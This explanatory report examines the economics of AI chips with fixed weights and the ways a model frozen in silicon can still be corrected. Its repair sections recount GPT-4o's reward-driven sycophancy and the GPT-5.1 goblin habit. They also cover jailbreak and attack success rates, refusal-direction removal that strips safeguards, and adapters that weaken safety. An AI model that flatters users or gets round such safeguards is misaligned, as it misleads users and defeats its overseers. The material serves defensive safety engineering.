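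The comparison should use a GPU that serves many users at once. Suppose an H100 runs Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights for 200 users, each with about 1,500 tokens of text in a 16-bit cache. To generate one token for each user, it reads 8 gigabytes of weights and 39 gigabytes of cache, which takes at least 14 milliseconds and limits it to about 14,000 tokens per second. At 60% of that rate and SemiAnalysis's lowest price of $1.17 per hour, a million tokens cost about 4 cents. This assumes the GPU is always busy, which is easier to achieve than keeping a fixed-weight chip busy.

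At 4 cents, each fixed-weight chip does work that would cost about $10,700 a year on H100s. The number of chips needed to recover the NRE is:

| Years in service | N = $2 million | N = $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 890 | 13,300 |
| 1 year | 270 | 4,000 |
| 3 years | 70 | 1,050 |

A chip in service for less than about three and a half months does not recover its own $3,000 cost, so no production volume is large enough to break even.

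Few services need 270 chips, which at half load generate almost 200 billion tokens a day, enough for almost 200 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The chip's speed makes the NRE harder to recover, because the expense is spread over fewer chips. A service that generates 10 billion tokens a day needs only 14 chips, so the NRE adds about $143,000 to the cost of each. In the first year, a million tokens would cost about 56 cents, 14 times as much as on the H100.

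The other inputs differ greatly in importance. Starting from 1,000 chips, one year and an NRE of $2 million, changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Cents per million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 2.0 |
| The wafer costs twice as much, or half as many dies work | 2.1 |
| Four months in service | 5.7 |
| 100 chips | 8.7 |
| 10% utilisation | 9.7 |
| NRE of $30 million | 12.4 |
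| Three years in service | 0.7 |

Wafer price and yield, which outsiders know least about, barely affect the result. Utilisation matters far more. At 10%, the fixed-weight chip costs more than twice as much per token as the H100.

The comparison also depends on the GPU. In SemiAnalysis's tests of gpt-oss-120B, the newer MI355X cost 1.1 cents per million tokens, while the H100's results work out to about 3.6 cents. If the MI355X were cheaper by the same ratio on Llama 3.1 8B, it would cost about 1.2 cents per million tokens. At half load, a fixed-weight chip used for one year would then never pay for itself, and one used for three years would need a run of about 330 chips to break even, even with the lower NRE. The fixed-weight chip would do better if its total output were higher than 17,000 tokens per second, but Taalas has not published a higher figure.

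When a model is spread over several chips, each chip in a copy needs its own masks, so the cost of the masks is divided by the number of complete copies rather than by the number of chips. Liu and colleagues' figure of $44.3 million for new weights in gpt-oss-120B would add $44,300 to the cost of each copy if 1,000 were made.

### How long models stay in service

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish retirement dates for the models they offer to developers. Five examples:

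| Model | Release | Retirement | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | July 2025 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 002 | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |

Some models last longer. OpenAI kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 available for more than two years. But for the leading companies' commercial models, one year is a more realistic assumption than three.

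A model gets heavy use for less than a year, because many customers move to its successor well before the developer retires it. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a second version with new weights in October, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Each was the newest Sonnet for three or four months.

Manufacturing takes up part of a model's service life. If a chip really takes two months from finished weights to working cards, a model that stays in service for 12 months can run on the chip for 10 of them, and a model that is the newest for four months has only two left as the newest once the chip is ready. Techzine points out that designing, testing and manufacturing a chip usually takes many months and often years. On that schedule, the provider might retire the model before the chip arrived.

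These numbers support Google's decision. Suppose a version of Gemini had one trillion weights in 50 chips, and Google wanted 2,000 copies. At two masks for each of the 50 chips, the masks would cost about $43 million, which Google could afford even three times a year. But each version would also need 100,000 chips. Even if Google could reuse the servers and lost only $1,000 per chip, replacing the chips would cost $100 million each time. Google would also have to manufacture and install 100,000 chips every few months while already short of capacity.

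Replaceable weights avoid this waste because Frozen v2 can stay useful across versions of Gemini that share an architecture. But Google has to choose that architecture long before 2028. If its researchers then find a better one, Google will have to do without it on these chips or retire them early. How likely this is depends on design details the engineers have yet to settle. A chip that fixes only the order of steps within a layer could run a model with more layers, but not if it also fixes the size of every matrix.

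### Steady work for older models

Fixed weights best suit a small model with a routine job, such as sorting messages or translating product descriptions. Once the results are good enough, the operator may have little reason to change the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run it, so no provider can end the service. Taalas chose an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the HC1. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova were still running Llama 3.1 8B when Taalas presented the chip, 19 months after Meta released the model.

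Techzine argues that the industry is far from using the full potential of older models. It adds that new laws and a growing wish among AI companies to slow down could keep today's models in use longer. Either would help fixed-weight chips. But it expects specialised chips to become outdated faster than GPUs do. Even for routine work, a newer model might give the same quality with half as many weights, and a GPU operator could switch to it immediately.

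Once an operator has bought the chips, the old model is very cheap to keep running, because electricity costs less than 0.1 cents per million tokens. The operator might therefore keep a fixed-weight model in service long after it would have replaced the same model on a GPU, even when the newer version is safer.

A fault can also end a model's service early. If the operator of 1,000 chips has to withdraw the model after two months, it will have spent $5 million on the chips and the NRE and saved about $1.8 million in GPU costs. The operator loses the remaining $3.2 million unless an adapter or another writable part of the system can correct the fault.

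## The GPT-4o rollback: which repairs need new weights

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous weights. With fixed-weight chips, it could have changed the prompt just as quickly, but it could have restored the previous weights only if it had enough chips containing them.

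### How the update made the model sycophantic

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that tailors its answers to please the people who rate them instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving the model's memory of users and newer training data, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Each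 change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial and the new reward signal both measured approval, so a more agreeable model would do well on either.

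### The same week with fixed-weight chips

| Date | What OpenAI did | The same step with fixed-weight chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the new weights to all users | Switch on chips ordered about two months earlier |
| 26–27 April | Monitored use and found the problem | No change |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt | No change |
| 28–29 April | Returned to the previous weights, in about 24 hours | Send users to chips with the old weights, or to GPUs |

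The system prompt is ordinary text, so a fixed-weight chip processes it like any other input. OpenAI says the new prompt removed much of the harm, but it still considered a full rollback necessary.

The rollback would be easy if the old chips were still in the servers and could handle all the traffic. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so the operator would have to keep a very large number of chips idle. If it had scrapped the old chips, the factory could make more with the existing masks, but production would take weeks. The operator would need GPUs or the imperfect prompt in the meantime.

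An operator could reduce this risk by running each new model on GPUs before ordering chips. OpenAI found the fault within days of the full release, so a month of public use would have been more than enough to reveal it. But a trial also delays the chips. If a model is the newest for four months and chips take two months to make, a month's trial leaves only one month in which the chips run the newest model.

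GPT-4o changed even faster than that. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every ten weeks. If manufacturing took two months, each version's chips would have arrived less than two weeks before the next version was released.

A chip could avoid this by fixing only the pre-trained model in silicon and keeping the post-training changes in an adapter. Each of these updates involved new post-training, so a rollback could mean loading the previous adapter. But OpenAI has not published how much the weights changed between versions, and a small adapter might not hold all the changes.

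### Where a fix can go

The two repairs to GPT-4o are at opposite ends of a range. A developer can also add a small set of weights, put learned numbers in front of the prompt, change the model's intermediate results (its activations) as it runs, filter what goes in and comes out, or shut the service down. The times in this table are approximate:

| Where the fix goes | What it can repair | Time needed | Who can apply it | Can it reach an offline fixed-weight chip? |
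|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Almost anything that retraining can correct | About a day on GPUs once the weights exist, two months or more for new chips | The developer, with the chipmaker | Only if someone replaces the chip |
| Adapter | Refusals, tone, access to some knowledge | Hours or days to train, milliseconds to load | Whoever controls the adapter memory | Yes, if someone loads it on site |
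| Learned prefix or activation change | Refusals, toxic or biased language | Hours to train | Whoever controls the software that runs the chip | Yes, if someone loads it on site and the chip allows it |
| System prompt | Habits that the model can drop when told to | Minutes to hours | The operator, and sometimes the user | Yes, if someone updates the local software |
| Input and output filters | Requests and answers that a classifier can recognise | Hours to days | The operator | Yes, if someone updates the local software |
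| Withdrawal of access | Every fault, at the cost of every useful function | Minutes for an online service | The operator | No, unless the device needs online permission to run |

Only the first of these needs new base weights. In a data centre, the operator of a fixed-weight chip controls all the other levels and can combine them. If the chip is in a robot or phone without an internet connection, someone has to bring the fix to the device and its owner has to accept it. An owner who gets wrong answers has good reason to accept the fix, but one who wants the harmful answers can refuse it or remove it later, because the original weights are still in the chip.

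Filters leave the model unchanged, but they can need as much hardware as the model does. One widely used filter, Llama Guard 3, is a language model with 8 billion weights, as many as the HC1 holds. Large filters can also be unreliable. In *HyperSafe* (2026), the newer, 12-billion-weight Llama Guard 4 missed about 6.5% of the harmful prompts in two test sets and 53.6% in a third.

### A fault that OpenAI fixed with a prompt

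In 2026 OpenAI had to correct a model when new weights were not practical, even though the model ran on ordinary hardware. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward signal for this personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data.

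In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin references. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless they are clearly relevant.

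OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction. Removing an instruction about goblins is harmless, but anyone who controls the software could remove a safety instruction just as easily. A prompt is therefore much better at correcting a model's bad habit for well-meaning users than at stopping someone who wants dangerous answers.

### A learned prefix of 50 tokens

Prompt tuning produces a learned prefix, which goes in the same place as a system prompt but can have a much stronger effect. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 artificial tokens in front of the user's prompt. In Llama 2 7B, each token is 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 weights, or 0.003% of the model.

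They trained the prefix in two stages while keeping the model's weights frozen. The first stage trained it to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, and the second to make the model more likely to give those answers than its own worse ones. Training took 1,079 examples and 1.7 GPU-hours. The prefix file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

Arif and colleagues tested the prefix on prompts that tend to provoke toxic language. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of several answers was toxic, and MMLU is a general knowledge test:

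| Model | Toxic rate, unmodified | With the prompt "Generate safe responses" | With the prefix | MMLU, unmodified | MMLU with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23 8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The plain safety prompt barely helped, but the prefix helped a great deal, and only Aya lost much of its general ability. However, when the researchers generated 25 answers to each prompt, the patched Llama 3 8B still gave at least one toxic answer to 45.8% of the prompts.

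They also tried the method on three models that they had first made too compliant. These models used 4-bit weights, which makes the test more relevant to fixed-weight chips. On 320 harmful requests, the prefix cut the success rate from 68–70% to zero. It also cut the success rate of three known kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 100% to zero.

These perfect scores should be treated with some caution. One of the attacks had only five tries per request, and Arif and colleagues leave stronger attacks as an open question. The patched models' answers had the same perplexity as the safer models' to four decimal places, so both probably gave the same stock refusal. A model that refused everything would also have scored zero, and the researchers did not measure how well the models handled harmless requests with this prefix.

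The chip needs a way to accept the prefix. In Liu and colleagues' design, the operator could put it in the writable embedding tables. In a chip like the HC1, the operator could calculate the prefix's KV cache on a GPU and copy it into the SRAM, if the chip allows this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 50 tokens takes up 6.6 megabytes, about a sixth of the space a rank-16 adapter needs.

### An adapter that switches on for risky requests

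An adapter usually affects every answer, including the harmless ones. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a gate, a small network of 664,129 weights that reads the model's intermediate results for the prompt and gives it a risk score g between 0 and 1. For a frozen matrix W, an input h and an adapter ΔW, the model then computes:

Wh + g × ΔWh

A prompt that scores 0 gets the original model's answer, and one that scores 1 gets the full effect of the adapter. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the results were:

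| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| All weights retrained | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Adapter with gate | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

Retraining all the weights gave no better protection than the adapter and caused more needless refusals. For this kind of fault, an owner of fixed-weight chips might therefore lose little by being unable to change the base weights. The gate preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, though not its score on MMLU. The gate worked less well on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.8% to 9.6%.

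The gate is also a weak point. It scores the prompt once, before the model answers, so a harmful request that gets a low score bypasses the adapter. *CLEAR* reports an exploratory test on Gemma in which attackers altered the model's intermediate results directly. They succeeded in up to 18.4% of cases against the gated adapter, compared with 31% to 54% against one that was always on. Ordinary users can't make such changes, so the test is weak evidence of how well the gated adapter resists cleverly worded prompts.

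A chip designer also has to guess where future repairs will need adapters. *CLEAR* puts them on the query and value matrices, whereas *BitROM* got the best results for their size by putting them on the value, output and down matrices. A chip with adapters only in *BitROM*'s positions could not run *CLEAR*'s repair as published, because it would have none on the query matrix. To run that repair, the chip would also need to send the intermediate results to the gate and multiply the adapter's output by g.

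### Hiding knowledge that stays in the chip

Some faults concern what a model knows, such as private data or details useful for making weapons. Unlearning methods try to remove this knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, do it with an adapter that multiplies the output of the feed-forward block in some of the middle layers by a matrix U. It works in four steps:

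1. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every output unchanged.
2. The researchers run texts that the model should still understand and record the block's outputs.
3. They find the directions in which these outputs hardly vary, and allow U to change only in those directions.
4. Within that limit, they choose U so that outputs for the unwanted topic move away from those that would make the original answer more likely.

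Wang and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.5% → 35.8% | 44.5% → 33.1% | 60.8% → 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% → 31.6% | 47.2% → 22.9% | 63.1% → 59.0% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 45.2% | 49.7% → 27.4% | 72.6% → 71.0% |

(The paper almost certainly swapped the unmodified Llama's two hazard scores by mistake, since biology is the higher score for the other models.) Zephyr lost more than 11 points on MMLU, a large loss given that the forgetting was incomplete. Yi kept nearly all its ability but still scored well above chance on biology.

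For Zephyr, the table gives the compact version, in which U is the identity matrix plus a rank-32 change in seven layers. A chip with ordinary adapters could run this version without new circuits. The down matrix produces the feed-forward block's output, so multiplying that output by U has the same effect as adding a rank-32 adapter to the down matrix. These adapters have about 4.1 million weights in total across the seven layers, a tenth as many as a rank-16 adapter on every matrix would need.

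The adapter leaves the hazardous knowledge in the frozen weights. Wang and colleagues note that removing the adapter restores the original computation, which is useful if the repair goes wrong. But anyone who can switch the adapter off also gets the hazardous knowledge back.

In *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried unlearning on a manufactured chip. They stored a small face-recognition network in an array of 128 by 128 resistive memory cells and kept a rank-6 adapter in SRAM. After they trained the adapter to forget one of the people the network had learned, the network confused that person with another. They then taught it a new face.

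Those base weights can be rewritten, but setting a cell precisely can take around 50 attempts. Updating only the adapter cut write energy by a factor of 93 compared with changing the base weights. Lin and colleagues call the result approximate unlearning and do not claim certified removal of the information from the whole model. The experiment shows that keeping the base weights fixed and updating only the adapter works in hardware, though on a network far smaller than any language model.

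### When one repair undoes another

A GPU operator can replace a patched model with a new version that includes all the earlier fixes. On a fixed-weight chip, the fixes accumulate in the same small writable space until the next re-spin. Arif and colleagues tested this kind of accumulation on Llama 2 7B by training one prefix to correct several faults in turn. Training against toxic language alone cut the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. The rate rose to 58% after further training against gender bias, and to 85% after training to refuse harmful requests. By then the model handled 94% of the harmful requests safely, but the prefix had lost most of its effect on toxic language.

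Separate prefixes did no better. Using three one after another gave a toxic rate of 93%, and averaging their weights gave 99%. An adapter has more weights, but Arif and colleagues point out that adapters can lose earlier training in the same way. The operator of a fixed-weight chip should therefore repeat the tests for every earlier fault whenever it adds a fix.

Repairs at different levels can also interfere with each other. Some systems use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's intermediate results and raises an alarm when they look harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) left such a probe unchanged while adding adapters to the model. After safety training, the probe's error was about 5.5 times as large as after the same amount of general training, probably because the safety adapters made harmless prompts score more like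 harmful ones on the probe. If a chip has a built-in probe, at least the probe's alarm threshold should be writable.

Writable adapters can also weaken a model's safeguards, so it matters who may load them. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) notes that the publisher of such an adapter may be careless rather than malicious. In *HyperSafe*'s tests, adapters trained for ordinary tasks raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. A second addition to the model brought the rate back below 1% and changed task accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But this addition was 3–4% of the model's size, and at 8 bits per weight it would take more than a fifth of the HC1's transistors.

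## The Pentium division bug and unpatchable boot ROMs

Chipmakers sold processors with permanent faults long before anyone built a language model into a chip. In 1994, an error in a table inside Intel's Pentium processor caused wrong results in some divisions, and Intel eventually offered every owner a replacement. More recently, Apple and NVIDIA have sold chips whose read-only start-up code has security flaws that no update can remove.

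### Missing entries in a division table

The Pentium divides much as people do on paper, but in base 4. At each step it looks up the next digit of the answer in a table, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by 4. The digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit in the next step corrects it, so the chip can use rounded numbers for the lookup. The lookup uses 7 bits of the remainder and 4 bits of the divisor, so the table has 2,048 entries.

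This works only while the remainder stays below 8/3 (about 2.67) times the divisor. If the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor, the correct digit is 2, and the next remainder is 4 × (2.6 − 2) = 2.4 times the divisor, which is within the limit. If the table returns 0 instead, the next remainder is 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 times the divisor. Even choosing the largest digit cannot bring it back below the limit, so the rest of the answer is wrong.

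Some entries in the Pentium's division table contained 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries when copying the table into the circuit. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff reconstructed the whole table by reading the transistor pattern under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries and concluded that Intel had used the wrong mathematical boundary when calculating the table. Divisions never use 11 of these entries and use the other five extremely rarely.

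Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, worked out the Pentium's division method from a list of its wrong answers, without owning a Pentium. He predicted that 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 would give one of the worst errors. The correct answer is 1.33382044, but the Pentium gave 1.33373906, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. Most errors were far smaller, in the ninth or tenth digit.

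The Pentium had a built-in circuit that tested this table by running through the addresses and calculating a checksum, which would have revealed a damaged entry. The chip passed because it contained exactly the table Intel had designed. A factory test of a fixed-weight chip has the same limitation. It can confirm that the chip contains the model the developer ordered, but not that the model is safe.

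### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel discovered the bug in its own tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design for later chips. In June, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed inconsistent results in his calculations with prime numbers. By late October he had traced them to the Pentium, and his email about it soon spread online. Intel and IBM then published very different estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer:

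| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely. IBM Research (1994) objected that ordinary arithmetic produces risky divisors much more often than chance would. For example, a computer's result for 4.1 − 1.1 is slightly off 3, and its binary form contains a long string of ones, which makes it a risky divisor. IBM estimated that 1 in 1,000 divisors was risky and that, with a risky divisor, 1 in 100,000 numerators would cause an error.

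The two companies disagreed even more about how many divisions a user performs. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions per second for 15 minutes a day. With IBM's number of divisions and Intel's error rate, a user would get one wrong answer about every six years.

IBM sold a competing processor, and Shirriff considers its examples contrived. He knows of nobody except Nicely who noticed the bug in real use. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) also reports that no Mathematica user had encountered the bug in actual work. But small errors are easy to miss, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they were rare. In an independent study that appears in Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Vaughan Pratt found error rates from one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand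 for the most vulnerable applications. Edelman (1997) doubted that anyone could evaluate the risk to users.

A language model's failure rate depends on its inputs in the same way, and some users look for inputs that make it fail. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts is therefore little reassurance. Anyone could also reproduce the Pentium's error every time by typing Coe's numbers into a spreadsheet, and the Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker thought this was why the public reaction was so strong. Similarly, a jailbreak that works on one fixed-weight chip should work on every other chip with the same weights, unless the operators have added other protections.

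### A software workaround and a $475 million charge

MathWorks, which makes the mathematical software MATLAB, developed a workaround with Coe, other outside experts and engineers from Intel:

1. Before each division, the program checks eight bits of the divisor. These bits have 256 possible values, and only five of them are risky.
2. If the divisor is safe, the program divides normally.
3. If it is risky, the program first multiplies both numbers by 15/16. This leaves the answer unchanged but moves the divisor out of the risky range.

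In Coe's example, the program would divide 3,933,595.3125 by 2,949,119.0625 and get the correct answer. The Pentium calculates with more digits than it stores, so the scaling introduced no rounding errors. But each software company had to add the check to its own programs, and customers had to install the new versions.

The workaround depended on knowing exactly which inputs were risky and having a harmless equivalent for each. An input filter for a language model can only estimate which prompts are risky, and a request for instructions for making a weapon is still harmful after it is reworded.

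Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Eight days later, Intel (1994) offered to replace the chip free for any owner who asked, at any time during the computer's life, and apologised for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring". Customers had already filed many lawsuits claiming that Intel had breached its warranties and failed to disclose the problem.

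Intel recorded a $475 million charge in its 1994 accounts for replacements and for stock that had lost value. It had shipped roughly 6 to 7 million Pentiums, so the charge was about $70 to $80 per chip. Replacing an HC1-sized chip would cost about $3,000 under the earlier cost-per-token assumptions, although that includes a card and server that the operator might be able to reuse.

Intel also had two advantages that the maker of a fixed-weight chip might lack. It had corrected the design months earlier, and many owners could exchange the processor themselves. A faulty card in a data centre is also easy to exchange, but a chip soldered into a phone is hard to replace. Even with both advantages, Intel expected to need several months to make enough replacements.

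Intel filled in the missing entries and also put a 2 in every unused entry next to them. The Pentium stores the table as a compact logic circuit. The new contents were much more regular, so the circuit needed 74 rows instead of 112, and almost the whole pattern of transistors changed. A small correction to the weights in Guan and colleagues' phone chip could also change almost all of its transistor pattern.

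### Start-up code that nobody can update

When a phone or games console starts up, the processor first runs a short program in its boot ROM. This program checks that the manufacturer has approved the next piece of software before running it. Because the program is read-only, an attacker can't replace it, but the manufacturer can't fix flaws in it either. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust* warns that owners may have to take devices with such flaws out of service.

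Researchers have made three major flaws of this kind public since 2018:

| Chips | Year made public | Devices that remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Tegra X1 | 2018 | Early Nintendo Switch consoles, Google's Pixel C tablet, NVIDIA's Shield media box |
| Apple A5 to A11 | 2019 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X, some iPads, Apple Watches, iPods and Apple TVs |
| Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5 | 2026 | iPhone XS, XR and 11, and Apple Watches with the S4 or S5 chip |

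Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, of the security organisation CERT/CC, concluded that only replacing the device guarantees protection from the 2019 flaw. The later flaw affects chips that Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) notes that devices with these chips will have the flaw for as long as people use them.

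Apple limits the harm by keeping the keys to users' data in a separate security processor, which neither flaw compromises directly. An attacker also needs to have the phone in hand, and restarting it removes any software changes made using the 2019 flaw. Apple told SecurityWeek that attackers cannot use the 2026 flaw to read files, photos or messages directly, and that its A14, S6 and newer chips are not affected.

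Cisco (2018) released a software update that protects its products containing the Tegra X1 without changing the ROM. The flaw is in a recovery mode that the products do not need in normal use, so the update disables that mode permanently, even if someone later installs older software.

Cisco's customers had good reason to install the update, but many Switch owners wanted to use the flaw to run their own software. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) quotes a console hacker advising them not to update. Nintendo could still ban people from its online network for playing pirated games, and correct new consoles in the factory. But tens of millions of people had already bought a Switch, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in PC Perspective's *thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy nintendo switch* (2018). Some owners of offline fixed-weight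 chips could also refuse safety patches.

### Microcode updates and ROM override tables

Some chips have a small amount of writable memory for correcting what is in their ROM. A processor carries out complicated instructions by running short internal programs called microcode. The original Pentium's microcode was entirely in ROM, but the Pentium Pro of 1995 also had SRAM for up to 60 replacement microinstructions. The start-up software loads them each time the computer is switched on.

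Intel had added this memory for testing, and Shirriff writes that the division bug made the company realise how useful it could be for repairs. A microcode update could not have changed the Pentium's division table, but it could probably have added the 15/16 scaling to the division instruction, which would have corrected every program at once. Intel has since used microcode updates against problems as serious as Spectre, a security flaw in how processors run instructions ahead of time. Replaceable microcode is older than the microprocessor. IBM's System/360 computers of 1964 stored microcode on plastic sheets that a technician could exchange.

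An override table is even simpler. It lists a few ROM addresses and new contents for each. Whenever the processor requests one of these addresses, it gets the new contents. *Fuses*, a page on the hobbyist wiki Nintendo Switch Brew, shows such a table from a Switch.

The Switch's table consists of fuses, which the factory can set only once. According to a forum post quoted in HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*, the factory then blows another fuse that prevents any further changes. The table could have corrected the flaw in consoles already in people's homes, but Nintendo could no longer write to it. Leaving the table writable would have been risky, because an attacker could have used it to replace the start-up code.

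### What an override table would cost in a fixed-weight chip

A fixed-weight chip could have an override table for individual weights. Each entry would hold a weight's position and its new value. Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion weights, so a position takes 33 bits. With a 4-bit value, each entry takes 37 bits, or 222 transistors of SRAM. The chip would also need circuits to apply the changes.

| Weights to change | Share of the model | Transistors for storage | Share of the HC1's 53 billion |
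|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 2.2 million | 0.004% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 222 million | 0.4% |
| 9 million | 0.1% | 2.0 billion | 3.8% |
| 241 million | 3% | 53 billion | 101% |

A table with 9 million entries takes up as much SRAM as a rank-16 adapter. In Liu and colleagues' design, the weights are wires and have no addresses to intercept, but the chip could calculate the effect of the changes separately and add it to the result:

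y = Wx + Sx

Here W contains the fixed weights, and S contains the difference between the new and old value of each changed weight. Nearly all of S is zero, so the chip only has to store and multiply its few nonzero entries.

This would work well for manufacturing defects. A tester can find a wrong weight by comparing the chip's results with a simulation, and the correct value is in the developer's file. Correcting even one weight can matter. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could stop a model from producing meaningful text. A table with 10,000 entries would cost almost nothing and could save chips that the factory would otherwise throw away.

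### Are a model's unwanted behaviours in one place?

Harmful behaviour is harder to correct this way because it comes from training, so the developer's file contains the same fault. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that make Llama 2 chat models refuse harmful requests. Removing about 3% of the weights destroyed much of this protection and hardly affected the models' other abilities. Overriding 3% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B would take as many transistors as the whole HC1 contains.

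Other results suggest that a behaviour can be simple to describe even when it involves billions of weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction, a pattern in the model's intermediate results, that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing the pattern stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

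The same removal can be written as a change to the weights. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, each matrix W that adds to these intermediate results becomes:

W − r(rᵀW)

In Llama 3.1 8B, this would alter nearly all of the 2.4 billion weights in the output and down matrices, far too many for an override table. But r has only 4,096 numbers, and the change to each matrix has the form of a rank-1 adapter. The writable memory a repair needs therefore depends much more on how simple the change is than on how many weights it affects.

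*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a broader fault. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers took a direction from one such model and used it to suppress the harmful answers in other versions, including some trained on different data. This is encouraging for fixed-weight chips, but the researchers had created the fault by briefly retraining a normal model. A fault that developed over a full training run might be harder to isolate.

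*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, so a repair that changes only one of them may be incomplete. Knowing where a model appears to store something also does not necessarily show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) used a standard method to find the layers that seemed to hold particular facts, but the results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

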